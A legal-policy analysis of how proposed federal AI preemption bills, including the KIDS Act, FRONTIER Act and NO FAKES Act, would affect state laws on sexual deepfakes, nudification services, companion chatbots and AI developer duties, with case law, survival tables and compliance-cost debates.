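Suppose a state required companion chatbots to advise minors to take a break after every hour of conversation. Both versions of the KIDS Act would require that advice after three hours of uninterrupted conversation.

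Under the March text, the state rule would be preempted only if it conflicted with the federal one. A company could obey both by giving the advice every hour, so it could not claim that complying with both was impossible. It could still make the argument that won the airbag case, that the federal choice was deliberate and the state was undoing it. The state would have a good answer, since nothing in the bill indicates that Congress meant three hours as a maximum. But the state would have to win that argument about Congress's purpose, because none of the March exceptions would clearly cover a civil rule written only for chatbots.

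Under the June text, the state could rely on the exception for greater protection. The company would be left to argue that hourly reminders don't protect minors better, perhaps because teenagers learn to ignore them. The act does not assign that question to an agency, so a court would have to decide it, probably in the state's favor.

A state ban on companion chatbots for minors would be harder to defend under either text. The federal rules assume that minors will use chatbots, and they require the chatbots to refer users who bring up suicide to a crisis hotline. A company could argue that a ban gives minors less protection by taking this help away. The state could reply that children who don't use the product need no protection from it.

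California's existing law is in a stronger position than either hypothetical. It already uses a three-hour interval and repeats the reminder that the user is talking to a machine, while the federal bill requires that disclosure only at the start of the first conversation and when the user asks.

State rules on sexual content would also add to the federal ones. The March text would have required chatbot companies to adopt policies on minors' access to "sexual material harmful to minors", which it defined as images and other visual depictions. The June text replaced this with "sexual exploitation and abuse", defined by a list of federal crimes that includes child pornography and enticement. Neither definition clearly covers a sexually explicit text conversation. The laws in California and Washington State do address explicit content for minors, and the June text would still allow this.

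### What the KIDS Act would mean for sexual deepfake laws

Neither version would have overridden most state laws on sexual deepfakes, because the bill regulates different conduct. It would require social media platforms to adopt reasonable policies against the sexual exploitation of minors, including CSAM. Chatbot companies would have a similar duty, but only toward users whom they know or should know to be minors. That duty would not cover adults who use a chatbot to make sexual images of a child, and it would not protect adult victims.

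The March text might have barred states from requiring some nudification sites to check users' ages. It defined a pornography site as one where more than a third of the material is sexual material harmful to minors, and some nudification sites could meet that definition. A ban like Minnesota's would have survived because it does not depend on age checks.

The exception for greater protection applies only to preemption by the KIDS Act. It would not shield a state law from the First Amendment, and the House text leaves Section 230 unchanged. Florida's requirement to remove intimate images would therefore remain as open to challenge on both grounds as it is now.

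State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules by suing in federal court after notifying the Federal Trade Commission. They could not sue a company while a federal case against it over the same violation was pending. A weak or slow federal case could therefore delay a state's case, which gives states a reason to keep their own laws.

### The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) is the best known part of the package. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn sponsor the Senate version. Its main difference from the House version is a duty of care, which would require platforms to "exercise reasonable care" in designing features to prevent and reduce certain harms to minors. The House version would instead require "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" and states that this does not create a duty of care.

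Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) identified the duty of care as the main dispute between the chambers on the day the House voted. The dispute also matters for state law, because if a state enacted its own duty of care, a platform could argue that the House deliberately left one out. Under the March text, this would have been a serious obstacle preemption argument, though the exception for tort law would have helped some claims. The June exception for greater protection largely removes that argument.

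The version of KOSA that senators introduced in 2025 would similarly have overridden only conflicting state laws and let states protect minors more strongly. If the Senate keeps that wording, the two chambers will agree on preemption but still differ on how much protection the federal law itself should give.

A Senate committee unanimously approved KOSA on August 5, according to Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). KOSA was one of four proposals the committee advanced that day, which also addressed AI chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

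### The offer to trade

*White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the White House offered to support KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and a federal age-verification requirement if Congress also overrode state AI laws. The age-verification requirement was the App Store Accountability Act. Blackburn was the main Senate negotiator.

The arrangement resembled Senator Marsha Blackburn's own TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which also combined children's protections with preemption. It also came close to meeting the condition she set in 2025, when she withdrew from the compromise with Cruz because Congress had not yet passed federal protections. The trade would enact those protections at the same time as preemption. The White House needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and children's safety was one of the few subjects on which both parties wanted a bill.

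The negotiators are not known to have published a text, so it is unclear which state AI laws they meant to override. The AI provision in such a deal could displace state laws, and so could the preemption clause in each children's bill.

The way Congress packages the bills would also affect the exception for greater protection, which in the House text limits what "this Act" may do to state law. If Congress added AI preemption to the KIDS Act as another title, a state could argue that the exception covered that title too and that its stricter chatbot law survived. The exception would not help the state if Congress passed AI preemption as a separate act. Drafters could settle the question by stating which provisions the exception covers, and companies that wanted preemption would have good reason to ask them to.

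### The App Store Accountability Act and state law

The App Store Accountability Act would require app stores to determine each user's age group, get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase, and share the user's age group with the app's developer. Senator Mike Lee of Utah and Representative John James of Michigan, both Republicans, introduced it in 2025.

Utah and Texas passed similar laws that year. A federal floor would let them keep any stricter requirements, but a clause like the one on pornography sites in the March KIDS Act would replace both laws completely. FOSI's warning about broad preemption wording in children's bills is especially relevant here because app stores operate nationally and would benefit from a single rule.

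The bill would have little effect on state laws against sexual deepfakes. It might make it harder for a 14-year-old to install a nudification app without a parent knowing, but it would not apply to services on ordinary websites or to adult users.

### The NO FAKES Act and state likeness laws

The NO FAKES Act would give people a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. Platforms would have to remove AI-generated deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires them to remove only intimate images. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the 2026 version of the NO FAKES Act, S. 4591, on June 18, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026).

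Of the three bills in the trade, the NO FAKES bill comes closest to state deepfake laws. Many states protect a person's name, image or voice through statutes or court decisions, and Tennessee's ELVIS Act extended that protection to AI copies in 2024. The NO FAKES bill introduced in the Senate in 2025 would have replaced state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, such as songs and films. It exempted state laws that existed at the start of 2025 and state statutes specifically about sexually explicit or election-related replicas.

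If the 2026 bill keeps those exceptions, the ELVIS Act would survive because of its date, and most sexual deepfake laws because of their subject. The bill could preempt much of a state's first digital replica law if it passed in 2026, even if an older law with identical wording remained in force.

The exception for sexual replicas may also be narrower than it sounds. The 2025 bill borrowed a federal criminal definition of "sexually explicit conduct", which covers sexual acts and lascivious displays of the genitals but not every nude picture. A person who shared a nudified photo showing only bare breasts could argue that the exception did not apply and that the victim had to use the federal claim. The victim could reasonably reply that a law against sexual abuse protects a different interest from a law on likeness rights, and that a fake nude is not much of an expressive work. Congress could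 settle this by exempting all state laws on intimate images.

### Supporters and opponents

Blackburn wanted the trade because she had long supported KOSA and NO FAKES, while the White House wanted it because its priority was to limit state AI laws. Technology companies had interests on both sides. Meta, for example, had backed Utah's app store law, which moves much of the work of checking ages from social media companies to Apple and Google.

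Child-safety groups had more to lose from a trade. Fairplay campaigned for KOSA for years and also helped organize the 2025 letter against the moratorium. A trade would give it the law it wanted but preempt state laws it had defended. The value of the trade would depend on which version of KOSA Congress passed. The duty of care in the Senate version would give families substantial federal protection. Under the House version, states might give up authority over AI in return for rules that several senators consider toothless.

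Free-speech groups opposed the trade, Stan reported, and had already objected to some of the bills in it. Civil liberties groups have long warned that laws requiring or encouraging age checks threaten privacy and free expression, according to Common Dreams' *Senate Panel Advances Kids Online Safety Package Despite Civil Liberties Concerns* (2026). After the House vote, McKinney urged the Senate to reject the package, writing for EFF that it sought to control Americans' web browsing and private messaging (*The House Passed The KIDS Act*, 2026).

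The House text partly addresses these objections by providing that KOSA does not require platforms to verify ages and that companies need not decrypt messages. But a platform that is liable for what it "should have known" about a user's age still has a strong incentive to check. The Congressional Research Service notes that, outside the context of obscenity, some courts have applied strict scrutiny to limits on minors' access to platforms and struck them down. The change to a "should have known" standard made the House bill more protective of children, but it also gave opponents a stronger First Amendment argument.

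A federal law that let states set stronger rules would not resolve the Electronic Frontier Foundation's concerns, which apply equally to state age-check laws. Child-safety groups, by contrast, object to preemption mainly because it removes stronger state rules.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

The KIDS Act is pending in the Senate. As far as is known, the full Senate has not voted on it or on its own version of KOSA since the August committee vote, and has not voted on the 2026 NO FAKES bill. Congress has not enacted any of the bills in the proposed trade, and the White House and Blackburn have not announced a final agreement.

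By September, lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development, though McDaniel saw no quick route to a law (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). If the bills lapse on January 3, the June vote will not bind the new House, and members will have to renegotiate the exception for greater protection.

Democrats are set to hold both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). House Democrats objected to the March text, so this makes a trade for broad AI preemption less likely, which should help the states. But Trump would still have to sign any children's bill and could ask for preemption in return.

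Two of the Senate's negotiators are also leaving to become governors. *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit* (Skinner, 2026) reports that Blackburn won in Tennessee in November and that Amy Klobuchar, who has worked on the separate Senate AI draft, won in Minnesota. A broad federal override could reach a law in each state, the ELVIS Act in Tennessee and the nudification ban in Minnesota.

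## Which state protections would survive

Congress has not enacted any of the proposals to override state AI laws, so no court has applied one to a statute on sexual deepfakes. Any forecast must rely on the wording of the proposals and on how courts have read similar wording in other fields. On that evidence, state laws that punish individuals would survive nearly all of the proposals. Whether laws that bind AI companies would survive depends on how courts interpret a few disputed phrases.

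### How courts read the decisive words

The broadest preemption phrase in common use is "relating to". In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), Texas wanted to police airfare advertisements under its general law against deceptive practices, but federal law barred states from enforcing any law "relating to" airline rates, routes or services. The Supreme Court held that this covered any state law with a "connection with, or reference to" them, including general consumer laws not aimed at airlines. It exempted only laws whose effect on fares was "too tenuous, remote, or peripheral".

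The 2025 moratorium and the 2026 AI bills use narrower terms than "relating to", such as "regulating", although FOSI found "relating to" in several children's bills. In AI policy, the phrase has appeared mostly in exemptions. The December 2025 order rules out recommending preemption of state AI laws "relating to" child safety, and the FRONTIER Act exempts laws "specifically relating to the protection of minors". The states would benefit if courts read the phrase in these exemptions as broadly as in *Morales*. However, "specifically" suggests a narrower exemption, which might exclude a law that protects people of all ages.

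A state law can fit an exemption from preemption and still be preempted because it frustrates a federal purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a suit over a missing airbag, the federal car safety statute provided that meeting a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law". The Supreme Court agreed that this savings clause kept injury suits outside the statute's express preemption clause. It still ruled for Honda, five to four, because the savings clause did not suspend "the ordinary working of conflict pre-emption principles".

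The size of this danger depends on how a bill is drafted. In *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the list of protected state laws opens with "Nothing in this section", so it limits only the section on state law. A company could still argue that a state child-safety rule frustrates another part of the act, but the argument would have little support because the other parts concern catastrophic risk. The KIDS Act leaves less room for this argument because its exception for stricter state laws applies "notwithstanding" its rule on conflicts.

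The presumption against preemption favors the states. Courts assume that federal law leaves the states' traditional powers alone unless Congress has shown a "clear and manifest" purpose to displace them. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court applied this presumption and upheld a jury verdict for a patient injured by a drug with an inadequate warning label, even though the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the label. The manufacturer objected that the federal government had regulated drug labels for more than a century, but the Court answered that the presumption depends on the long presence of state law in a field, even if federal law is there too. The Court also refused to defer to the FDA's statement that federal approval preempted such suits, which should help any state that has to contest the FTC's proposed policy statement on AI accuracy.

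A ban on possessing abuse images clearly falls within the states' traditional powers. If a state imposed a duty on AI developers, a company would argue that states have no tradition of supervising how anyone trains software, while the state would argue that the law protects children's health. The presumption against preemption helps states most against a bill that overrides only conflicting laws, as the KIDS Act does. It would help less against a moratorium, because several appeals courts no longer apply it to express preemption clauses.

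### Whether a law that names AI is generally applicable

Most of the AI preemption proposals exempt "generally applicable" laws. Bullock thinks this term clearly excludes a statute like California's SB 53, which puts new requirements only on AI companies. He expects courts to disagree about other statutes.

A statute can mention AI and still be generally applicable. North Dakota's law on intimate images covers those that are "real, altered, or computer-generated", so AI is one of several ways to commit the same offense. The White House framework supports this reading, because its example of a generally applicable law is a CSAM ban that also covers AI-generated material. The FRONTIER Act exempts generally applicable laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers", which suggests that a law could name AI and still qualify for the exemption if it did not single out the companies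 that build models.

A law that treats automation more harshly than the same act done by hand is harder to defend as generally applicable. Cantwell argued in a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee that many states' robocall laws would fail the Cruz–Blackburn test because they restrict telemarketers who use automatic dialers more than those who dial by hand. A state law that banned AI-made fakes but not Photoshop fakes would have the same problem.

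Bullock's hardest example is Tennessee's ELVIS Act. Legislators passed it in 2024 because of AI, but it bans copying an artist's voice by any technological means. Minnesota's ban on nudification services is similar. The official summary by Davis and Pampuch describes the banned tools by what they do and how little skill they require, without mentioning AI, though in practice AI makes such tools possible. A court might call the ban general if it looked only at the wording, but probably not if it looked at the effect.

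### Whether protecting adults counts as child safety

Most sexual deepfake laws protect people of every age, but the exemptions in the recent federal texts mention only children. The Cruz–Blackburn compromise was broader. Its list of examples included laws protecting a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness", though the burden test applied to them too. The later proposals dropped that category.

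A state could argue that a deepfake law covering all ages is also a child-safety law, since it gives a 15-year-old victim the same remedies as an adult. That might satisfy an exemption for laws "relating to" child safety. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could respond that such a law does not "specifically" concern minors. A court might then let the state enforce the law only when the victim is a child. States could prepare for this by putting the protections for minors in a separate section that could stand on its own.

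The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that fewer than 1% of the sexualized images Grok generated showed children, so an exemption from preemption that covered only child victims would leave out nearly all of the people affected.

How much the gap matters depends on the proposal. Adults would keep most of their state protection under the Great American AI Act draft, the FRONTIER Act and the KIDS Act, because those bills would not preempt most of the laws that protect them. They would have lost much more under the moratorium, and could lose some under the White House framework. Federal law would replace only part of what they lost, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act gives victims no right to damages for a deepfake.

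The FRONTIER Act could weaken state protections for adults by barring state incident-reporting rules. The incidents it lists include "material failure of a safety mitigation", which could describe a nudity filter that stops working. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* raises a related concern, that drafting problems could extend the Act's preemption beyond catastrophic risk to patient and consumer safety laws. Congress could fix the reporting clause by limiting it to catastrophic harm.

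### Results for six kinds of law

A state law "survives" if the federal text would not displace it, though the First Amendment or Section 230 could still defeat it. The Cruz–Blackburn compromise column applies only to states that accepted the new broadband money. The White House framework column shows what would happen if Congress copied the framework's wording.

| State protection | House moratorium, 2025 | Cruz–Blackburn, 2025 | White House framework | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | KIDS Act, House text |
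|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime of possessing AI-generated CSAM | Survives | Disputed | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Crimes and lawsuits over sexual deepfakes | Crimes survive, lawsuits disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Ban on nudification services | Falls | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Survives | Survives |
| Platforms' duty to remove images | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
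| Duties on companion chatbots | Falls | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Survives | Survives |
| Child-safety duties on model developers | Falls | Falls | Falls | Disputed | Survives | Survives |

### Crimes and lawsuits against individuals

Criminal possession laws are the least likely of the six protections to be preempted. In *Big Headlines, Modest Impact* (2026), Farmer, Brigagliano and Kubik of the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend conclude that federal laws based on the White House framework would explicitly leave these state laws in place. By their count, all but five states have updated their criminal laws to treat AI-generated images of minors as CSAM.

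Only the effect of the Cruz–Blackburn compromise is disputed. Arnold and Bullock expected companies to go to court over whether CSAM laws met the burden test, while the R Street Institute read the same words as confirming that general laws were exempt. The state has the better argument for a law like North Dakota's. The compromise protected laws that addressed AI to serve their "broader underlying purpose", and the purpose of a CSAM statute is much older than AI. The burden also falls on the person who keeps the images. The state's argument would be somewhat weaker for a separate offense covering only AI-generated images.

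The House moratorium on state AI laws exempted criminal penalties, but not a victim's right to sue over a sexual deepfake. Suits against individuals, such as a classmate who shared a fake, would probably have survived anyway, because they regulate the individual and the moratorium applied to laws regulating AI models and systems. Suits against the company behind the tool probably would not have survived.

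Cantwell argued that the compromise put criminal laws on intimate images at risk because those laws might specifically burden the AI systems used to make the images. This argument is weak for North Dakota's statute, which treats real and fake images alike, and stronger for Minnesota's 2023 statute, which covers only deepfakes. Minnesota could still have cited the compromise's reference to a person's image and likeness in defense of its law.

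The White House framework would stop states from unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. A law that bans sharing any realistic fake, however it was made, would survive, but a law that covers only AI fakes would be vulnerable to preemption. The exemption for laws protecting children would not help if the victim were an adult. Farmer and colleagues also conclude that the framework would displace state laws on digital replicas in Arkansas, California, Illinois, Tennessee and New York, whether or not Congress put a federal protection in their place. They were writing about commercial copies of a person's voice or likeness, but a defendant could argue that a sexual deepfake statute belongs in the same category.

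### A nudification ban, worked through

Suppose a state forbids companies to offer any service that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. A company that offers one pays a civil penalty for each unlawful use, and victims can sue it. A user who makes such an image commits a misdemeanor. The law protects both adults and children.

Under the House moratorium, the misdemeanor would have survived as a criminal provision. The company's penalty would not have survived, because the state's ban restricts software that runs on AI. The state could have saved that penalty by making the violation a crime, but it would then have had to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and the victims' right to sue the company would still have been uncertain.

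Under the Cruz–Blackburn compromise, the misdemeanor would have had a fair chance, since it punishes the user's conduct. The ban that carries the company's penalty would probably have failed the burden test on Arnold and Bullock's reading, because nearly all of its cost falls on AI companies. On R Street's reading, the result would depend on whether the ban is generally applicable, since the list of examples added nothing. The state's best reply would be that the burden is not "undue", and no burden seems undue for a service that exists to undress people in photos. A company with a general image generator could more plausibly argue that policing every request is a disproportionate burden, so the same ban might have survived against ClothOff but failed against xAI.

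**White House framework.** The company could argue that the state is penalizing it for what its user did, which the framework would forbid. The state would answer that it is punishing the company's own act of offering the service. The company's stronger argument is that a ban on the automatic tool would burden a use of AI that is otherwise lawful. In general, an adult who paints or edits a fake nude of another adult by hand, and shows it to nobody, breaks no law, and the ban would still allow that. Minnesota's law makes this contrast explicit by exempting tools that require real skill. The misdemeanor is vulnerable to the same argument.

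The state could defend its ban on nudification apps where the victims are children, because the framework would spare generally applicable laws that protect children. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office said in *Judge denies X.AI's attempt to stop Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) that nudification apps had been used to generate child sexual abuse material as well as to harass people. A state would point to such uses to present its ban as a child-safety law. The ban would most likely survive for children, if a court accepted that it was generally applicable, and fall for at least some adults.

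Under the Great American AI Act draft, the misdemeanor would survive because using a tool is not developing a model. The ban on companies probably would too. The draft, as quoted by Out of Control, protects state laws on the "offering, or use of any artificial intelligence system, product, or service" built on a model.

The dispute comes from Bullock's functional test, under which a law is preempted if companies can realistically obey it only by changing how they develop models. A company running a general image generator would argue that filters always miss something, and that only a retrained model would be safe enough when each use of the technology can bring a penalty of up to $500,000, as it can under Minnesota's law (MPR News, *Despite lawsuit, Minnesota's nudification law is in effect*, 2026). The state could answer that the company can switch off edits to photos of real people, which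 requires no training. A service built only for nudification could comply even more simply, by shutting down. The state should win this argument, but its statute would be at greater risk if it banned "developing" such a tool, as Texas's law does for systems intended to produce CSAM or illegal deepfakes.

The ban falls outside all three subjects the FRONTIER Act bars because it requires no disclosure about catastrophic risk, no audit and no incident report. The state would not need the exemption for minors, so it would not matter that the ban protects adults.

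**KIDS Act.** A company can obey both the act's rules and a state ban on making fake nudes. The act's exception for greater protection would also support the ban as it applies to children, and the act imposes no duty regarding adults that the ban would contradict.

MultiState lists Texas and California as states that target operators of nudification services. Their laws would face the same analysis, though the details would vary with their penalties and with whether they cover building a tool or only providing one.

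### Removal duties, chatbots and developers

A duty to remove intimate images survives every proposal because it does not regulate AI. Florida's law applies to a platform that hosts an altered sexual image, whatever tool produced it. A company might argue that the moratorium covered the law because platforms use automated systems to rank and moderate posts. Cantwell made a version of this argument about state laws on harmful algorithms. It fits those laws much better than a removal duty, which requires a platform to delete a file but lets the company choose how. A state that limited the duty to AI-generated images would lose some of this protection from preemption.

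Companion chatbot laws would have fallen under the House moratorium because they regulate AI systems and California's carries civil liability. The compromise would probably have preempted them too, though that is harder to judge. It named child online safety, so a state could argue that Congress had classed such laws as generally applicable. But Cantwell objected that a rule making chatbots identify themselves applies only to AI. The phrase "broader underlying purpose" supports her objection, because a law written solely for chatbots may have no broader purpose.

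Farmer and colleagues think legislation based on the White House framework would also preempt the periodic reminders that California and New York require. However, the framework's list of powers left to the states includes "particular laws to protect children", and the administration let chatbot rules go ahead in Tennessee and Nebraska. A court would give more weight to the words Congress enacted than to how the White House treated individual bills.

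Even if chatbot statutes were preempted, states could use other laws against the same companies. Kentucky has sued the chatbot company Character.AI under the state's general data protection law. Farmer and colleagues think such laws would probably survive, as would the design codes that several states apply to all online services likely to attract children, although the framework does not say so.

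Published readings differ most over the Great American AI Act draft. ARI argues that chatbot rules require retraining the model, which businesses using someone else's model cannot do. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that laws on companion bots would be unaffected, and Out of Control agrees. Bullock thought such laws might or might not survive, citing Idaho's as an example. The draft is unlikely to preempt Idaho's law, which puts its duties on the operator of the service and exempts a model's developer from liability for another company's violations. ARI's argument is strongest for rules on what a chatbot may say to a minor. It is weak for rules requiring reminders and crisis referrals, which an operator can add without changing the model.

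The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* reports that Obernolte's spokesperson said he wanted to protect children through separate legislation. If the draft had passed alone, states would have had to rely on its general exemptions until that legislation became law.

Child-safety duties on model developers, such as those in Utah House Bill 286, are the most exposed to preemption. The moratorium would have blocked them as regulation of AI, and the compromise would have blocked them because they apply only to AI companies. The framework would keep states from regulating AI development at all. Under the Great American AI Act draft, a duty to plan for reducing harm to minors from a chatbot already in use would probably survive, because it concerns a product after release. A duty to test a model before release would be preempted, because the draft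 counted decisions about such testing as development.

The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would preempt the same Utah bill's sections on biological weapons and cyberattacks but preserve its child protection plans under the exemption for minors. That exemption covers harms "arising from the use of AI systems", so it may not cover a rule keeping abuse images out of training data. Such a rule should survive anyway, because it addresses none of the subjects the Act preempts. The KIDS Act would also preserve Utah's child protection plans, because they are a stricter protection for minors.

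### Where existing law is the greater danger

The Constitution or Section 230 is a more immediate threat to most of these laws than any bill in Congress. The First Amendment is the main threat to possession laws, but only when a state applies them to images of invented children, especially images kept at home. Laws against sharing deepfakes of real people face a smaller First Amendment risk.

The First Amendment threatens nudification bans more than preemption does. Reuters reported that a federal appeals court halted Minnesota's ban on October 2, 2026, in xAI's First Amendment case, while none of the proposals that might preempt the ban has been enacted. According to MPR News, xAI sued to defend its users' speech as well as its own, so the challenge is broader than a dispute over one company's product. Section 230 would become the greater threat only if a court accepted that the user, not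 the company, creates the image.

No federal proposal would displace state removal duties, but Section 230 probably already preempts much of what Florida and Utah require. Only a change to Section 230, such as the repeal in Blackburn's draft, would remove that risk.

Whether a chatbot law would survive depends on what it requires. Rules on what a chatbot may say to minors restrict speech by its content and could face strict scrutiny. Limits on design features may face a much easier test, since courts have found that some of them do not restrict speech, according to the Congressional Research Service. A required reminder to take a break might count as a design rule, or courts might uphold it as a factual disclosure. A state that requires a parent's consent also has to account for the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which already governs how companies collect data from children under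 13. FOSI considered Florida's chatbot bill vulnerable on that ground.

Developer duties are the exception, because preemption threatens them at least as much as the First Amendment does. A company could object that requiring it to publish a safety plan compels speech, but courts sometimes allow states to require factual disclosures. The company would have a simpler case under a federal statute that reserved the regulation of model development to Congress. Bullock's larger worry about the Great American AI Act draft was that it would block laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. Those would include child-safety duties on developers, which few states have yet tried to impose.

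## The case for one national rule and the case for state authority

Supporters of preemption argue that companies cannot reasonably follow 50 sets of AI rules. Opponents answer that Congress would remove working protections and put little in their place. Both sides tend to treat state AI laws as one group, but statutes on sexual deepfakes, which mostly punish individuals, raise different problems from rules on how companies build AI models.

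### The arguments for one rule

In January 2026, more than 40 groups, most of them conservative or tied to the technology industry, asked Congress to temporarily override certain AI-specific state laws while it wrote a national framework. They argued in Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) that differing state laws reduce competition because large companies can absorb the cost and startups cannot. The head of Stop Child Predators also signed the letter, so child-protection groups are not unanimous on preemption. The signers did not ask for an exemption for laws on children.

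Supporters often add that the patchwork of state laws helps China. Fortune's commentary *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) contrasts American startups with Chinese companies that follow one national framework, but concedes that Beijing does not regulate lightly. The comparison therefore supports a uniform federal rule better than it supports the 2025 moratorium, which would have blocked state laws without replacing them.

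Another argument for a national rule is democratic accountability. A company that operates nationwide often follows the strictest state's law everywhere, so California's legislature can end up setting policy for Texans who cannot vote it out. Andreessen Horowitz argued in *Setting the agenda for global AI leadership* that even a handful of states with different rules for AI models could slow development. The firm invests in AI companies, but its point has some force because a developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state.

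Past technologies can help show when one state has too much influence. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found that an unusual state law has rarely justified federal action unless it was also badly designed and likely to become a national standard. Vermont's 2014 requirement to label genetically modified food met those conditions. Experts broadly agreed that such food posed no extra risk, and about half the states were considering similar rules. Within a month of Vermont's law taking effect, Congress replaced it with a much weaker federal standard.

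In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins saw no state AI law that met all the conditions. The case for federal action on advanced models has grown stronger since then because California, New York and Illinois now regulate the developers of those models. Critics consider Minnesota's ban on nudification services too broad, but few states have copied it, and a court has already halted it.

Supporters of a national rule also argue that speech rules should not vary by state. An image that is legal in one state may be illegal in the next, and a company may block it everywhere to avoid lawsuits. But the First Amendment already limits every state, and judges have struck down several deepfake laws without help from Congress. A badly written federal rule would also restrict speech in all 50 states.

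### What compliance would cost

The largest cost estimate comes from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Its officials Crenshaw and Richards (2025) warned that applying Colorado's original AI law nationwide could mean up to 713,000 fewer jobs and $53.7 billion less in economic output by 2030. Their estimate builds on a study by the Common Sense Institute (2025), a Colorado research group unrelated to Common Sense Media.

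The institute estimated that Colorado would lose about 40,000 jobs in six industries because of the law. Its researchers assumed, without measuring, that the law would raise production costs by 1%, and put that figure into an economic model to show what even a small burden could do. Crenshaw and Richards then wrote that the institute "projects" a 1% fall in productivity, and extended that figure to the whole country.

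The institute's estimate of up to 30,359 lost jobs in the technology sector is no more reliable, because it assumes that Colorado's law would do as much damage as the European Union's 2018 privacy law, after which the average venture capital deal shrank by about 40%. Neither estimate counts most benefits to consumers.

The Chamber's calculation estimates what one strict law would cost if every state had it, and a federal version of the same law would cost just as much. It also does not isolate the extra cost of state laws that differ, which is the cost relevant to preemption. Brennen (2026) reported in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that Colorado has since scaled the law back.

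California's official estimates are easier to check. Economists hired by the state estimated the cost of new rules on risk assessments and automated decisions, and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute reviewed their work in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025). After talking to people in industry, the economists allowed 120 hours for a company's first risk assessment, which comes to $6,768 at $56.40 an hour. For automated decisions, they relied mainly on their own judgment and allowed 240 to 360 hours of programming, or about $22,000 to $33,000 per company.

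Rinehart thought these figures were too low and asked three AI chatbots to estimate the hours. Two put the first risk assessment at 400 to 580 hours. Chatbot estimates are weak evidence of what companies spend, and Rinehart called all such estimates "heroic".

He put the ten-year cost of the risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion, using the state's numbers. But the state expected them to cost about $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each later year, which adds up to less than $800 million.

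Two other common figures have similar limits:

- **$16,000 a year for a small California business.** Crenshaw and Richards included privacy and cybersecurity rules in this figure. In the state's estimates, cybersecurity accounted for about $2 billion of the $3.4 billion first-year cost.
- **17% of the cost of building an AI system.** The App Association (2025), a trade group, took this from a study funded by the European Union. It describes the cost of complying with regulation, not the cost of differences between states.

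In the Chamber's figures, 65% of small companies were concerned about the cost of conflicting state and local laws, and a third said they would use AI less if they faced rules like those in Colorado and California. States can reduce that burden through exemptions. Colorado's original law exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees from risk assessments, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence.

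None of these estimates covers a law on sexual deepfakes. Crenshaw and Richards even praised the TAKE IT DOWN Act as the kind of targeted law that policymakers should keep passing.

### How many AI laws states have enacted

Supporters of preemption often cite the number of state AI bills, which exceeded 1,000 in 2025. Most bills fail, and many that pass place no duty on any AI company. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counted 136 laws from 1,136 bills. The count includes anything connected with AI, such as study groups, school budgets and self-driving cars. Only 26 of the 136 laws placed duties on private companies that develop AI or use it in their business. Sixty-five dealt with deepfakes.

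Other researchers used different definitions and got different totals. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* has later figures for the full year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* covers only bills that could affect private companies. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* found that nearly 400 of the 1,500 bills in the National Conference of State Legislatures' database had nothing to do with AI. Hayden's (2026) *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, counted three years of enacted laws, including budgets.

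| Count | Years | Bills introduced | Laws enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState, November 2025 | 2025 | 1,136 | 136 |
| MultiState, full year | 2025 | 1,208 | 144 |
| New York University, reported by Brennen | 2025 | Not given | 159 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 2025 | 210 | 20 |
| UC Davis | 2020–2025 | 1,116 | 175 |
| Hayden | 2023–2025 | Not given | 276 |

Hayden found that 33 of the 276 laws regulated developers or businesses that use AI, and only 12 states had passed those 33. This is strong evidence against the claim that 50 states are going in 50 directions, but weaker evidence against Andreessen Horowitz's concern, because one demanding law in California can affect every large AI company.

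States have continued to pass AI laws. According to Brennen, 29 states had enacted 109 more by July 1, 2026, compared with 121 laws in 39 states by the same date in 2025.

### Whether deepfake laws form a patchwork

State laws on sexual deepfakes differ in whether they cover invented children or only real ones, whether they require intent to harm or only a lack of consent, and whether the offense is a misdemeanor or a felony.

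These differences matter a great deal to defendants and victims but very little to AI developers, because a company that blocks sexual images of children and of people who have not consented will comply with nearly all of these laws. Different age limits would not create a conflict either, because federal child pornography law protects everyone under 18, even where a state sets a lower limit.

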